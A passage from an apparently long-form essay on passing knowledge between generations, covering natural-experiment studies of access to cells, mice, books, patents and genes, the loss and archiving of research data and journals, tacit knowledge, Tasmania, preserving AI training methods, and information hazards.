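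Dominik and colleagues also argue that open data can widen the gap between rich and poor. For example, clinics in a poor country might publish the genetic sequences of a local virus, and a company abroad might use them to make a vaccine because it has the laboratories the clinics lack. The company would make the profit even though the clinics did part of the work. The data may still save lives in both countries, so this unfairness is a reason to share the proceeds or help the clinics build laboratories, and only sometimes a reason to withhold the data. The gap can last for generations, because the company's successors inherit the laboratories along with the data.

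Chan favours the rule "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". His possible reasons for restricting access are privacy, the protection of nature, research security, national interests and Indigenous peoples' control over their own data. A map of the last nests of a rare bird, for example, would help poachers as well as biologists. He also wants funders to accept that people may refuse to collect data, or to train AI models on it, when nobody can govern its use properly.

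Chan says that openness for Indigenous knowledge should be conditional, and reversible if the community changes its mind. A community can close a database again but cannot undo its release, so its most important decision comes before the first release. Elders can still teach younger members how to use a medicinal plant without telling outsiders, but if those members move away, the knowledge may be lost to everyone.

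## Whether open access leads to more later discovery

The argument that open knowledge provides for later generations assumes that researchers discover more when they can freely use earlier results. Economists test this by measuring follow-on research, later work that builds on an earlier result. They mostly find that wider access leads to more of it, but the size of the effect depends on what had restricted access. Where the barrier was a patent on a human gene, the effect seems to be close to zero.

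### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose scientists cite articles about publicly available cell lines three times as often as articles about cells that one laboratory keeps to itself. The difference may come from openness, or from what economists call a selection effect, because the curators of public collections look for cells that many scientists want, and articles about those cells might have been popular anyway. Selection can also make restrictions look harmless. If companies patent the most promising genes, scientists may study patented genes more than others even though the patents discourage that research.

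The ideal test would be to open results at random, but hardly anyone would agree to that, so economists look for natural experiments. These are events, such as a curator changing jobs or a war breaking out, that change access to some results and not others for reasons unrelated to how good the results are.

Here is an invented case, in citations per article per year:

| | Before the event | After the event |
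|---|---|---|
| Articles whose cells became available | 10 | 12 |
| Similar articles with no change | 5 | 4 |

Comparing the two groups after the event suggests that openness triples citations. Comparing the first group with its own past suggests a rise of only 20%. But the articles with no change lost a fifth of their citations, as articles tend to do when they age, so the others would probably have fallen from 10 to 8. They received 12, which makes the effect of openness

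$$\frac{12/10}{4/5} = 1.5$$

or a gain of 50%. This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the event. Nobody can observe that, although researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand.

### Cells that moved to a public collection

An article about a tumour cell line is of limited use to someone who cannot get the cells. The scientist who grew them may refuse to send a sample to a rival, or send the wrong one. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, an especially vigorous human cancer line, had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Biological resource centres exist to prevent these problems. They test cells and microbes, keep them alive, and supply them to any qualified laboratory. The largest is the American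 Type Culture Collection (ATCC) in Virginia.

Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three cell collections that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. Two moved in the early 1980s because the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering were short of money, and the third moved starting in 1994 because its curator, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute. They matched 108 articles describing these cells with 108 others, choosing the most similar article from the same journal and year where possible.

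Overall, the articles about the transferred cells received more than three times as many citations as the others. Much of that difference was due to selection. In one calculation, these articles would have received about twice as many citations as the others even without the move, and the move raised their citations by a little over 70%. Estimates of this gain ranged from 57% to 135%, depending on the method. The gain grew from about 40% in the first years to over 125% after ten years, whereas scientists soon stop citing most articles.

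Furman and Stern found that scientists more often cited both the articles listed in ATCC's catalogue and similar articles by the same authors. If scientists had only been switching to the listed articles, they should have cited the similar ones less often.

The gain came almost entirely from later articles that covered several subjects. Articles in a single subject cited the original work slightly less than before. The gain across subjects is encouraging because useful results easily go unnoticed outside their own field, as Radon's theorem did. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports that citations rose by 70% for articles in leading journals and by 116% for the rest.

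Articles with a moderate number of citations before the move gained more from it than the most cited ones. A collection that stored only what scientists already wanted would therefore miss much of the benefit. Furman and Stern give the example of *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium found in a Yellowstone hot spring in the late 1960s. Nobody saw a practical use for it when ATCC received it. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis used it to develop the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that won him a Nobel Prize.

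The study's main weakness is that its findings rest on three transfers, two of them at almost the same time. The third accounts for only six articles. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of access, because scientists could already get the cells from the old collections. ATCC made them easier to get, tested them and promised to keep them. That combination is close to what a generation would want to leave its successors, but putting an article online without similar testing or a promise to keep it might achieve much less.

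### Mice without the patent terms

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. One produced oncomice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. The other produced Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can turn a chosen gene on or off in a single type of tissue. DuPont charged universities for licences and demanded a share of the income from later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, that removed these conditions for academic research. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), scientists then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for a mouse.

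Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared citations to articles describing these mice with citations to articles about mice that the agreements did not cover. The second group consisted of "knock-out" mice, in which scientists had disabled a gene by another method, and mice with natural mutations. Philippe Aghion gave these results in a lecture, *Économie de la science* (2016):

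| Citations to the articles on DuPont-controlled mice | Change after the agreements |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| Cre-lox mice only | +47% |
| Oncomice only | +27% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the article before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +14% (possibly chance) |
| From articles with a keyword new to that mouse | +26% |
| From articles with familiar keywords | −8% (possibly chance) |

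Most of the extra research came from newcomers, and much of it went in new directions. Laboratories that already had a licence could carry on as before, but a laboratory with a strange idea that would probably fail had little reason to pay for a licence to test it. Such ideas may still go untested when the patent owner is willing to license every promising project, because neither side knows in advance which ideas are promising.

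Before the agreements, scientists were already sharing oncomice informally, but they needed a further licence to move towards a medical application. Cre-lox mice were hard to get at all. After the agreements, citations to the oncomouse articles rose in applied journals, while citations to the Cre-lox articles rose in basic research.

Only 130 of the 2,171 articles described mice affected by the agreements, and 28 of those were about Cre-lox mice, so a few popular mice could strongly influence the result. The immediate effect is also uncertain. When the economists allowed the affected articles to follow their own citation trend, the initial gain fell from 30% to about 15%, and citations then grew about 5% a year faster than before. At that rate, the total gain would still reach roughly 40% after four years.

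In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that scientists did not develop fewer new mice once they lost control over how others used them, although defenders of patents would expect a decline. But many of the people making new mice were university scientists, who could still earn credit by publishing, and DuPont had acquired its patents before the agreements. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a company would pay to develop the next Cre-lox if it expected to have to give it away.

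### What two world wars did to access

In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. The Cato Institute says each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the book again, so no publisher had a lasting monopoly. Average prices fell by 25%, according to the American Economic Association.

Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, used this programme to study what happens when books become cheaper. They tracked English-language citations to 283 chemistry and mathematics books from 1920 to 1970 (NBER, *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science*, 2018). One comparison group was Swiss books in the same fields, which the programme did not cover. They also compared English-language authors with other authors citing the same book, because the American reprints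 were less useful to people elsewhere.

In an early version of the paper, Biasi and Moser called the increase in citations compared with the Swiss books "dramatic", and it was larger for books whose prices had fallen more. The books had been in print before 1942, but a chemist at a poor college could not easily get them. Using library records, Biasi and Moser found that the cheaper books reached less affluent institutions and that citations increased most in places that had gained copies. New doctorates and patents that used knowledge from the books followed the same pattern.

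The programme is an imperfect test of copyright. American publishers presumably chose to reprint the books they expected wartime chemists to need, and scientists might have cited those more anyway. Comparing readers of the same book partly addresses this problem. The war must also have interrupted normal imports from Germany, so some of the gain may have come from having the books at all, and a 25% discount might do less in peacetime.

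The First World War had the opposite effect. Scientists on the two sides lost contact after 1914, and once the war ended, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger's *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) found that scientists cited recent foreign research less and that their papers' titles became less similar to those of foreign papers.

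Scientists who cite the best recent work tend to write better papers themselves, but that alone doesn't show that reading it helps. Three economists point out on VoxEU that the physicists behind quantum theory in the 1920s mostly cited each other and would have been productive anyway. The First World War allowed a better comparison, between scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad and those who had relied on leading research from home.

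Schwarz and his co-authors found that the first group fell behind after 1914. Its scientists published less in top journals, produced less of the work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Output fell twice as much for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

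This suggests that access to a small amount of outstanding work matters most, which seems at odds with Furman and Stern's finding that middling articles gained more than famous ones. Both can be true, because scientists in normal times will go to great lengths to get the most famous cells or papers, so a public collection helps more with the others. A war, however, can cut scientists off from even the famous ones.

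In the wartime study, scientists lost journals, letters, visits and conferences all at once, and any of these losses could have caused the decline. The lost visits may have mattered a great deal, since Western laboratories found it hard to repeat the Russian sapphire measurements from publications alone. The war may also have disrupted some fields more than others. If scientists in the more disrupted fields had relied more on foreign work, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of losing access.

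### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. As Gross explains, the inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials, and the office lifted the vast majority of the orders when the war ended. Secrecy might therefore have lasted about five years for someone who applied in 1940, but only a few months for someone who applied in 1945.

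*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) used the sudden end of the secrecy orders to study the harm secrecy had done. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), an earlier version of the paper found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later inventors than those filed in 1940. If the length of secrecy explains the whole difference, four or five extra years of it reduced an invention's later citations by about 13% (1 − 1/1.15).

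That is a modest loss compared with the gains from opening the cell collections, although the two figures measure different things. When the secrecy ended, an application from 1940 was only a few years old. The inventions of 1945 may also have been more useful after the war because technology had moved on.

Some of the damage lasted longer than the orders. Gross found that companies subject to them moved their patenting into other areas of technology, and that this shift persisted until at least 1960. The orders also kept companies from selling their inventions, so the effect of lost sales is hard to separate from that of lost knowledge. But Gross also found that the policy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

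### Two answers about human genes

The economist Heidi Williams has studied whether private control over human genes holds back research, and has reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera were racing to read the human genome. When Celera read a gene first, it could restrict the use of that gene for up to two years, until the public project had read it too.

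Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's genes later received 20–30% less scientific research and product development. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, so even a short delay seems to have had lasting effects.

One concern is that Celera's genes were less interesting to begin with, because public scientists might have started with genes already linked to diseases. The NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* notes that the two groups used different methods, which partly determined who sequenced which gene first. Williams also got similar results from several kinds of comparison, although the genes were not assigned to the two groups at random.

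In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) looked at gene patents. They found strong evidence that patented genes had been more valuable even before the patents, so they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. On average, patents had no important effect on later research or commercial investment.

Sampat and Williams confirmed this with a method that relies on differences between patent examiners, which the legal scholar Lisa Larrimore Ouellette describes in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation* (2015). For example, suppose a lenient examiner approves 80 of 100 applications, a strict one approves 50 of another 100, and chance more or less decides which examiner gets each application. The two sets of genes should then be equally valuable, but the lenient examiner's set has 30 more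 patents. If every patent prevented one later study, that set would also have 30 fewer studies. If both sets have about the same number of studies, patents probably make little difference.

Both results can be right because they concern different restrictions. Celera controlled its data through contracts, so people had to accept its terms before using the data. A patent application discloses the gene, so the public could read the sequences in both the granted and the rejected applications that Sampat and Williams compared. Their estimate therefore measures the effect of the exclusive right alone, while the Celera estimate includes the effect of restricting the information. *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* (Williams, 2017), a later review, treats disclosure and the effect of patents on follow-on work as separate questions.

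Differences in enforcement may explain the rest. A biologist can study a patented gene without knowing about the patent, and the patent's owner may never find out or care. DuPont's patents affected research because DuPont insisted on its terms and could keep suppliers from distributing the mice. Some gene patents may still have done real harm if their owners were as strict as DuPont, even though the average effect was close to zero.

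In theory, such rights could either hinder or encourage later discovery. Williams (2010) explained in the working paper on Celera that negotiating for permission takes time and money, but ownership can also give someone a reason to see that a discovery gets used. In practice, a government that wants more follow-on research would probably achieve more by making data and materials easy to obtain than by abolishing gene patents.

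### What citations cannot count

Citations are a rough measure of discovery. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014) objected that earlier studies had looked only at intermediate steps, such as citations, and not at finished innovations. Williams and her co-author did better by including commercial products, but a new product may be hardly any improvement on the old one.

All these comparisons can also overstate the gain to science, because some researchers are only switching projects. Suppose 1,000 biologists each write one article a year, and 50 of them switch to a newly available mouse. Citations to the mouse will jump, and researchers using difference-in-differences will correctly conclude that access caused the jump, but there will still be 1,000 articles. Science as a whole gains only if the new projects are better than the ones the 50 biologists gave up. They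 probably are, since the biologists chose to switch, but the gain will be much smaller than one would infer from the citations. Furman and Stern checked for switching between closely related articles, which is the easiest kind to detect.

These studies also cover fairly short periods. The mouse study followed citations until 2006, eight years after the first agreement, and the cell study covered about two decades after most of the transfers. Biasi and Moser followed books for 28 years after the reprinting began, roughly one generation. A study that followed Radon's theorem for 28 years after publication would have ended in 1945, before hospitals had benefited from it. Early figures can exaggerate the benefit too, because a lead in knowledge tends to fade.

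Natural experiments become less reliable over longer periods because the comparison group also changes. If a rival laboratory reads about the new mice and copies the method, researchers can no longer use its mice to reliably estimate what would have happened without the agreements. After fifty years, the original discovery may have affected every scientist in some way.

These figures include hardly any harmful uses. A burglar who learns to open a lock from an article does not cite it. If an enemy engineer had copied a secret American radar design and patented an improvement, the patent would have counted as a success in a tally of follow-on inventions. This gap matters little for mathematics textbooks or mice with cancer, which few people could use to hurt anyone, but it matters for the inventions under secrecy orders because the whole purpose of the policy was to prevent harmful uses.

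Even a small risk can outweigh a large gain in research. Suppose publishing a method leads to 130 useful projects instead of 100, but creates a 1% chance that someone uses it to cause a disaster. The expected gain is 30 projects, so publication is worthwhile only if the disaster would do less harm than the good done by 3,000 such projects. Citation data can help estimate the number of extra projects, but not the chance of a disaster or the harm it would do.

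## How knowledge is lost between generations

Later researchers can build on a result only if they can still find it, read it and do what it describes. Radon's theorem at least stayed in print, but other records vanish within a few years or survive on disks that no working machine can read. Some remain legible, but their readers no longer have the skills to use them.

### Data left with their authors

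For *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, Vines, Albert and colleagues (2013) emailed authors to ask for the data behind 516 articles published between 1991 and 2011. All the articles analysed body measurements of plants or animals, which biologists have collected in much the same way for decades.

The authors sent 101 datasets and said they had another 20 but could not share them. For 37 articles, they had lost the data or could no longer access them. The fate of the rest is unknown because no email address worked for 131 articles, 194 requests got no answer, and 33 replies didn't say whether the data still existed. Among the 158 articles with a clear answer, the data survived for 86% of those published from 2001 onwards, but for only 53% of those from the 1990s.

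Vines and colleagues estimate that the odds of a dataset surviving fell by 17% with each year of the article's age. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds of 40 to 1, a chance of about 98%, would fall to roughly even after twenty years. The 17% is not the share of datasets lost each year. Researchers who wrote older articles replied as often as the others when their email address worked, so a lack of replies does not explain the decline. But people who have lost their data may be less willing to reply, in which case the true losses are larger.

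Some authors said their data were lost when a computer was stolen, and others thought theirs might be in their parents' attic. Several had the data on floppy or Zip disks but no longer owned a drive that could read them. Vines and colleagues suspect that more authors would have tried to recover old files for an important medical project or in return for co-authorship. So some of these datasets still exist, but the disks will eventually become unreadable.

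Vines and colleagues want journals to require authors to put their data in a public archive when they publish. Few had done so voluntarily, with data already available for only 13 of 529 otherwise suitable articles. Openness is a good way to preserve research data as well as share it, because the public copy doesn't depend on one scientist's filing habits.

### Free journals that vanished

But a public copy lasts only as long as someone looks after it. In *Open is not forever*, Laakso, Matthias and Jahn (2020) found 174 open-access (free-to-read) journals that had vanished from the web between 2000 and 2019, 154 of them completely. They counted a journal as vanished if less than half of its volumes were still freely available. To find these journals, they compared old and new lists to see which titles had dropped out, then used the Internet Archive's snapshots of old websites to find out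 when each journal was last online.

Half of the vanished journals had published for five years or less, and over a third disappeared within about a year of their last issue. Older journals vanished too, including a Polish medical journal that had started in 1946.

The 174 vanished journals equal only 1.2% of the number of titles in the main directory of open-access journals in 2019. Laakso and colleagues think the true number is much higher, because they could not find journals that no index had recorded. They also found almost 900 journals that had stopped publishing but were still online.

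Open journals are especially vulnerable because libraries don't pay for them. A library that spends thousands of dollars on a subscription has a reason to support an archive that preserves what it bought, but it has no such reason when the journal is free. Many small open journals also run on a university web page and have no money for archiving, and only 42% of those in the directory reported any arrangement for it. Charging readers can therefore help a journal survive, even though it prevents some people from reading it now.

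### How archives keep copies

In 1999, Stanford University's libraries started LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), the best-known system for preserving journals across many libraries. Each member library stores its own copies, and its computers regularly compare them with copies elsewhere. If a copy is damaged or missing, the library replaces it using another library's copy.

Replacing lost copies matters as much as the number of copies. Suppose three libraries each hold one copy of a journal, and each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in any given decade. If nobody replaces lost copies, there is about a 28% chance that all three will be gone after a century. If the libraries replace them at the end of every decade, the chance is only about 1%. These figures assume the losses are unrelated, but a budget cut or a fault in shared software could affect all three libraries at once.

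LOCKSS now has several relatives. Libraries and publishers run CLOCKSS together, and a non-profit organisation runs Portico as a central archive. The Public Knowledge Project's network serves journals that use its free publishing software. Laakso and colleagues give these yearly prices:

| Archive | How it obtains copies | Libraries pay | Publishers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCKSS | Libraries collect them automatically | $2,600–13,200 | Nothing |
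| CLOCKSS | It collects them, or publishers send them | $485–16,140 | $242–28,500 |
| Portico | Publishers send them | $1,600–25,500 | $250–82,000 |
| Public Knowledge Project | Its software sends them automatically | Nothing | Nothing |

All of these archives except LOCKSS are "dark", meaning they keep their copies closed until the publisher stops providing the journal. CLOCKSS had opened 64 of its 26,000 titles (about 0.25%), and Portico 138 of 33,803 (about 0.4%). Without the archives, readers might have lost those journals too. Laakso and colleagues print percentages roughly ten times too low, which makes archived journals look much safer than open ones in general.

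In *Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved*, Eve (2024) checked 7,438,037 items against the catalogues of eight archives. Every item had a DOI, a permanent identifier that takes readers to the item's current web address. If a publisher goes bankrupt, the DOI can lead to an archived copy, provided one exists. About 58% of the items were in at least one archive, and 28% seemed to be in none. Eve excluded the other 14% because they were too recent, were not journal articles or lacked usable dates.

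Most of the 28% of sampled articles for which Eve found no archived copy are presumably still on their publishers' websites. He also could not count printed copies or copies in university repositories. He took at most 1,000 items from each publisher, so a publisher with 1,000 articles counted as much as one with a million. Small publishers tend to have the weakest archiving, so the share of all articles without an archived copy is probably lower than 28%. Small publishers are probably also the most likely to close.

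Publishers that register DOIs with Crossref, the organisation whose records Eve used, already agree to make "best efforts" to archive their articles. Eve wants Crossref and similar organisations to set a minimum standard and penalise publishers that ignore it. Small journals would still need an archive they can afford. Archive fees are a clear example of the upkeep that Rawls requires in the steady state.

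### Whether people can uninvent a weapon

Even a perfect archive holds only codified knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of nuclear weapons programmes and designers' memories of their work to argue that designing these weapons also depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would become uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them rather than simply copy the old ones.

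The first atomic bomb was harder to design than the physicists had expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The physicists thought the hard part would be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

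But people who started again would have advantages that Los Alamos lacked in 1943: the published physics, much better computers, and the knowledge that such a bomb works. It is hard to say how much time these would save, because nobody has tried to rebuild a weapon after every experienced designer had died.

Designers could write down some of what they know before they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, covers knowledge that people have not put into words as well as knowledge that they perhaps cannot. Collins's laser worked only if an electrical lead was short, and that knowledge was tacit only in the first sense. Once somebody noticed that the lead's length mattered, they could have passed it on in one sentence.

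Gusterson (2005) describes weapons laboratories where scientists still practise their craft but can no longer test what they make. The laboratories are training new scientists to look after old weapons, using simulations and test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets. Even swapping one epoxy for another in an ageing weapon can alarm the design team. Skill therefore seems to weaken well before the last expert leaves. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. He thinks governments would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions that support the weapons, and set up new ways of governing what remains.

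If people can partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons through neglect, they can lose the ability to make useful things in the same way. Suppose a country stops making a vaccine because the disease has disappeared. Forty years later the disease returns. The written procedure is still in the archive, but everyone who ever made a batch has retired or died. A new team would have to find out for itself why some batches fail.

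To avoid losing the skill of making a vaccine, a country would have to keep paying people to make it while nobody needs it. This costs more than storing documents and looks wasteful until the disease comes back. Governments have paid for this kind of practice to maintain nuclear weapons, but a skill with no military use and no current customers may be harder to fund.

### Whether Tasmania lost its skills

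Anthropologists disagree about whether a whole society has ever lost skills because too few people were left to pass them on. The most famous proposed case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argues that the isolated Tasmanians gradually lost complex skills their ancestors had. Archaeologists have found Tasmanian bone tools at least 18,000 years old, but none from roughly the last 3,500 years. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

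In Henrich's model, a population contains $N$ people who learn a skill from each other, and everyone tries to copy the best of them. The typical learner falls short by an amount $\alpha$, which is larger for harder skills. But learners vary, as measured by $\beta$, and a few may do better than the person they copied. In each generation the average skill changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

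where $\varepsilon$ is a constant of about 0.577. Poor copying pulls the average down. A larger population pulls it up, because the best of many learners is likely to be better than the best of a few, and the next generation copies that person.

Henrich estimates that about 800 Tasmanians might have learned a given skill from each other. As an illustration, suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that there had been 4,000 learners before the island was cut off:

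| Change in average skill per generation | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier skill ($\alpha = 7$) | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder skill ($\alpha = 8$) | +0.87 | −0.74 |

The smaller population keeps improving at the easier skill but gets steadily worse at the harder one. Henrich thinks this matches the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while bone tools disappeared.

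He rejects the alternative explanation that the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their climate. People in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and made nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they were in contact with groups further north.

Dwight Read was an early critic of the model. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites his evidence that some small populations maintain highly complex technology. Henrich disputed this. Read (2012) later argued that the data from Tasmania and from fishing communities in Oceania, which people had used to support the model, do not support it.

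Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question whether the Tasmanians suffered such a loss. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that making one only meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which takes more skill. If the population had become too small to pass on difficult skills, it should have lost the canoes before the bone points. Henrich, however, describes the boats as crude rafts.

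Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copied the best craftsman. Studies of small societies suggest that children mostly learn from their parents, and population size does not affect skill in simulations where they learn only from their parents. Henrich had already found that if people learn partly from their parents, skills change more slowly but the minimum population needed to maintain them stays the same. His finding does not cover societies where people learn only within the family. Vaesen and colleagues add that people who notice their skills slipping can practise more.

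Comparisons between societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex technology. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause, such as a risky environment, and only two supported population size. But in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. This could be because larger societies have more specialists, who get more practice.

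*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes whose results went against the model. The planes flew further over successive generations when each person learned from one earlier maker, but not when they learned from two or four. The study suggests that people may have struggled to remember so many designs.

On this evidence, Tasmania is a weak example of a society losing knowledge. Henrich's mechanism may still operate where very few people practise a difficult skill and nobody has written it down. Writing helps because it gives learners something to check their work against when the best practitioner is gone.

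### What would survive of an AI technique

A computer can copy a file without any of the errors in Henrich's model. So an AI technique might seem almost impossible to lose, but a working method involves several things that survive in different ways. Suppose that a researcher fifty years from now wants to rebuild one of today's methods for training a language model:

| What has survived | What she could do with it | What she would still need |
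|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Run and study the finished model | Software to run it, and an account of how its developers trained it |
| Training code | Follow the procedure in detail | Data, and a way to run old software |
| Training data | Train a model on the same material | The method |
| Notes and logs from the original team | Avoid mistakes the team had already made | The code or a full description of the method |

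A later researcher who wanted to rebuild the method behind a trained model would mainly need the code and a clear explanation of it. She could then use different data, just as a CT scanner applies Radon's formula to new patients. She would also need the original data to rebuild the same model. An open-weight release, which lets people download only the trained model, gives her something she can use and examine but not necessarily the method. A fully open release also gives her the data, code and recipe.

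A model's weights are probably the easiest part to keep. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training data are harder to keep because they can be far larger and may include private or copyrighted material that an archive cannot make public. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, but the list becomes less useful as the pages disappear.

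The best-known archive for code is Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria launched in 2016. It collects publicly available source code and its change history, so a program can survive there after its developers delete their own copy. Model weights and large datasets have to be preserved elsewhere. Developers often put weights on commercial hosting sites, where the uploader can usually remove them. Some developers have promised to keep their old models, but a copy that only one company holds can be lost, much as a dataset on one biologist's computer can.

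Old code can also become unusable, like the biologists' Zip disks. A program that trains an AI model typically relies on other people's software and on particular chips, and it may stop working when either changes. A successor could rewrite it if the original team had explained what each part was for. Capable AI systems may make this much easier, although they cannot recover data that nobody kept.

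A team's experience is the knowledge most likely to be lost. People who have trained large models learn which settings fail and which warning signs they can safely ignore. Papers that report only the final settings leave most of this out. Teams can pass some of it on by publishing their logs, including those of failed runs, and copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

An AI technique is less likely than a bomb to be lost through neglect. Someone with a complete bomb design still has to make and assemble the parts, whereas working code already contains many of the choices that its developers learned to make through practice. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. This makes a useful technique easier to leave to later generations, but a dangerous one is also unlikely to disappear once its code has spread. Training the very largest systems may be an exception.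 If only a few people know how to keep such a run stable, and their employers keep that knowledge secret, it could be lost as easily as the plans for the scanner in Kyiv.

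## How a release can remove choices as well as add them

Publishing knowledge can take options away from later generations, just as losing it does. If someone publishes an article about how to open a householder's lock, she can't stop burglars from using it, even if she ignores it herself.

### Ignoring what one knows

Suppose a farmer must choose between wheat and rice before she knows whether the summer will be dry or wet, and both are equally likely. Wheat earns her 10 in a dry summer and 2 in a wet one, while rice earns 1 and 8. Wheat is the better bet, with an expected 6 against 4.5. If she can read a reliable forecast before sowing, she plants wheat for a dry summer and rice for a wet one, and expects 9. In general,

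$$E\left[\max_a u(a,s)\right] \ge \max_a E\left[u(a,s)\right]$$

where $u(a,s)$ is what she gets from action $a$ when the state of the world is $s$, and $E$ is the average over the possible states. On the left she learns the state before choosing, and on the right she has to choose first. The left side can never be smaller, because the forecast doesn't stop her from planting wheat every year. The exceptions for a lone chooser are mostly minor, like a film's ending that a viewer would rather not have heard.

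But the inequality assumes that her payoffs stay the same no matter who else learns $s$. Suppose exactly one of 100 households, each equally likely, will get an illness that costs $10,000 to treat, and each pays $100 into a common fund. A researcher then publishes a free test that predicts with certainty who will fall ill. The 99 healthy households leave the fund, and the remaining one has to pay the whole $10,000. Ignoring the test wouldn't help that household, because the others would still leave. Every household has lost the option of buying cover for $100.

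In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) gives an example of someone harmed by her own knowledge. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so a sensible opponent will give way. If she takes it off, she knows more but can no longer convince him that she will keep going.

### Comparing sets of options

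If a release adds some options and removes others, we need a way to compare the option sets before and after it. In 1990, the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three conditions for ranking sets by how much freedom they offer. The conditions are that any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, that two options offer more freedom than either one alone, and that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which offers more. They proved that the only ranking that meets all three conditions is the one that ranks sets by their number of options.

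Counting treats a third brand of painkiller as equal to the first antibiotic. David Kreps had suggested a better approach in 1979, which is to value a set by what its owner might later want from it. In a simple version, the value of a set $A$ is

$$V(A) = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u(x,s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that she turns out to have the preferences $s$, and $u(x,s)$ is how much she would then value option $x$. Suppose later people are equally likely to care most about pain or about infections. They value a painkiller at 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, and an antibiotic at 1 and 10. A set with one painkiller and one antibiotic is worth 10, since they will have what they want either way. A set with three equally good painkillers is worth only 6.

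Suppose a company publishes a cheap chemical process. It yields two new painkillers, but it also makes the antibiotic so cheap that careless use breeds resistant bacteria and the drug stops working. By count, later people's option set grows from two useful drugs to three, but its value falls from 10 to 6. Neither rule ever ranks a set below one of its subsets, so the harm appears only because we allowed for what other people would do with the process.

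Edith Brown Weiss applied similar reasoning to whole generations in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*, which set out her principle of conserving options. Under this principle, according to an essay in a volume for the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, the living should keep the resource base diverse and intact because they can't know later people's circumstances or what those people will consider a good life. Kreps's formula describes the same uncertainty. The principle covers knowledge because Brown Weiss included cultural resources as well as natural ones. She also wanted each generation to give its members fair access to what they inherit and to conserve that access for later people. Her principles can therefore support publishing a finding, but they can also count against it if publication would destroy something else that later people need.

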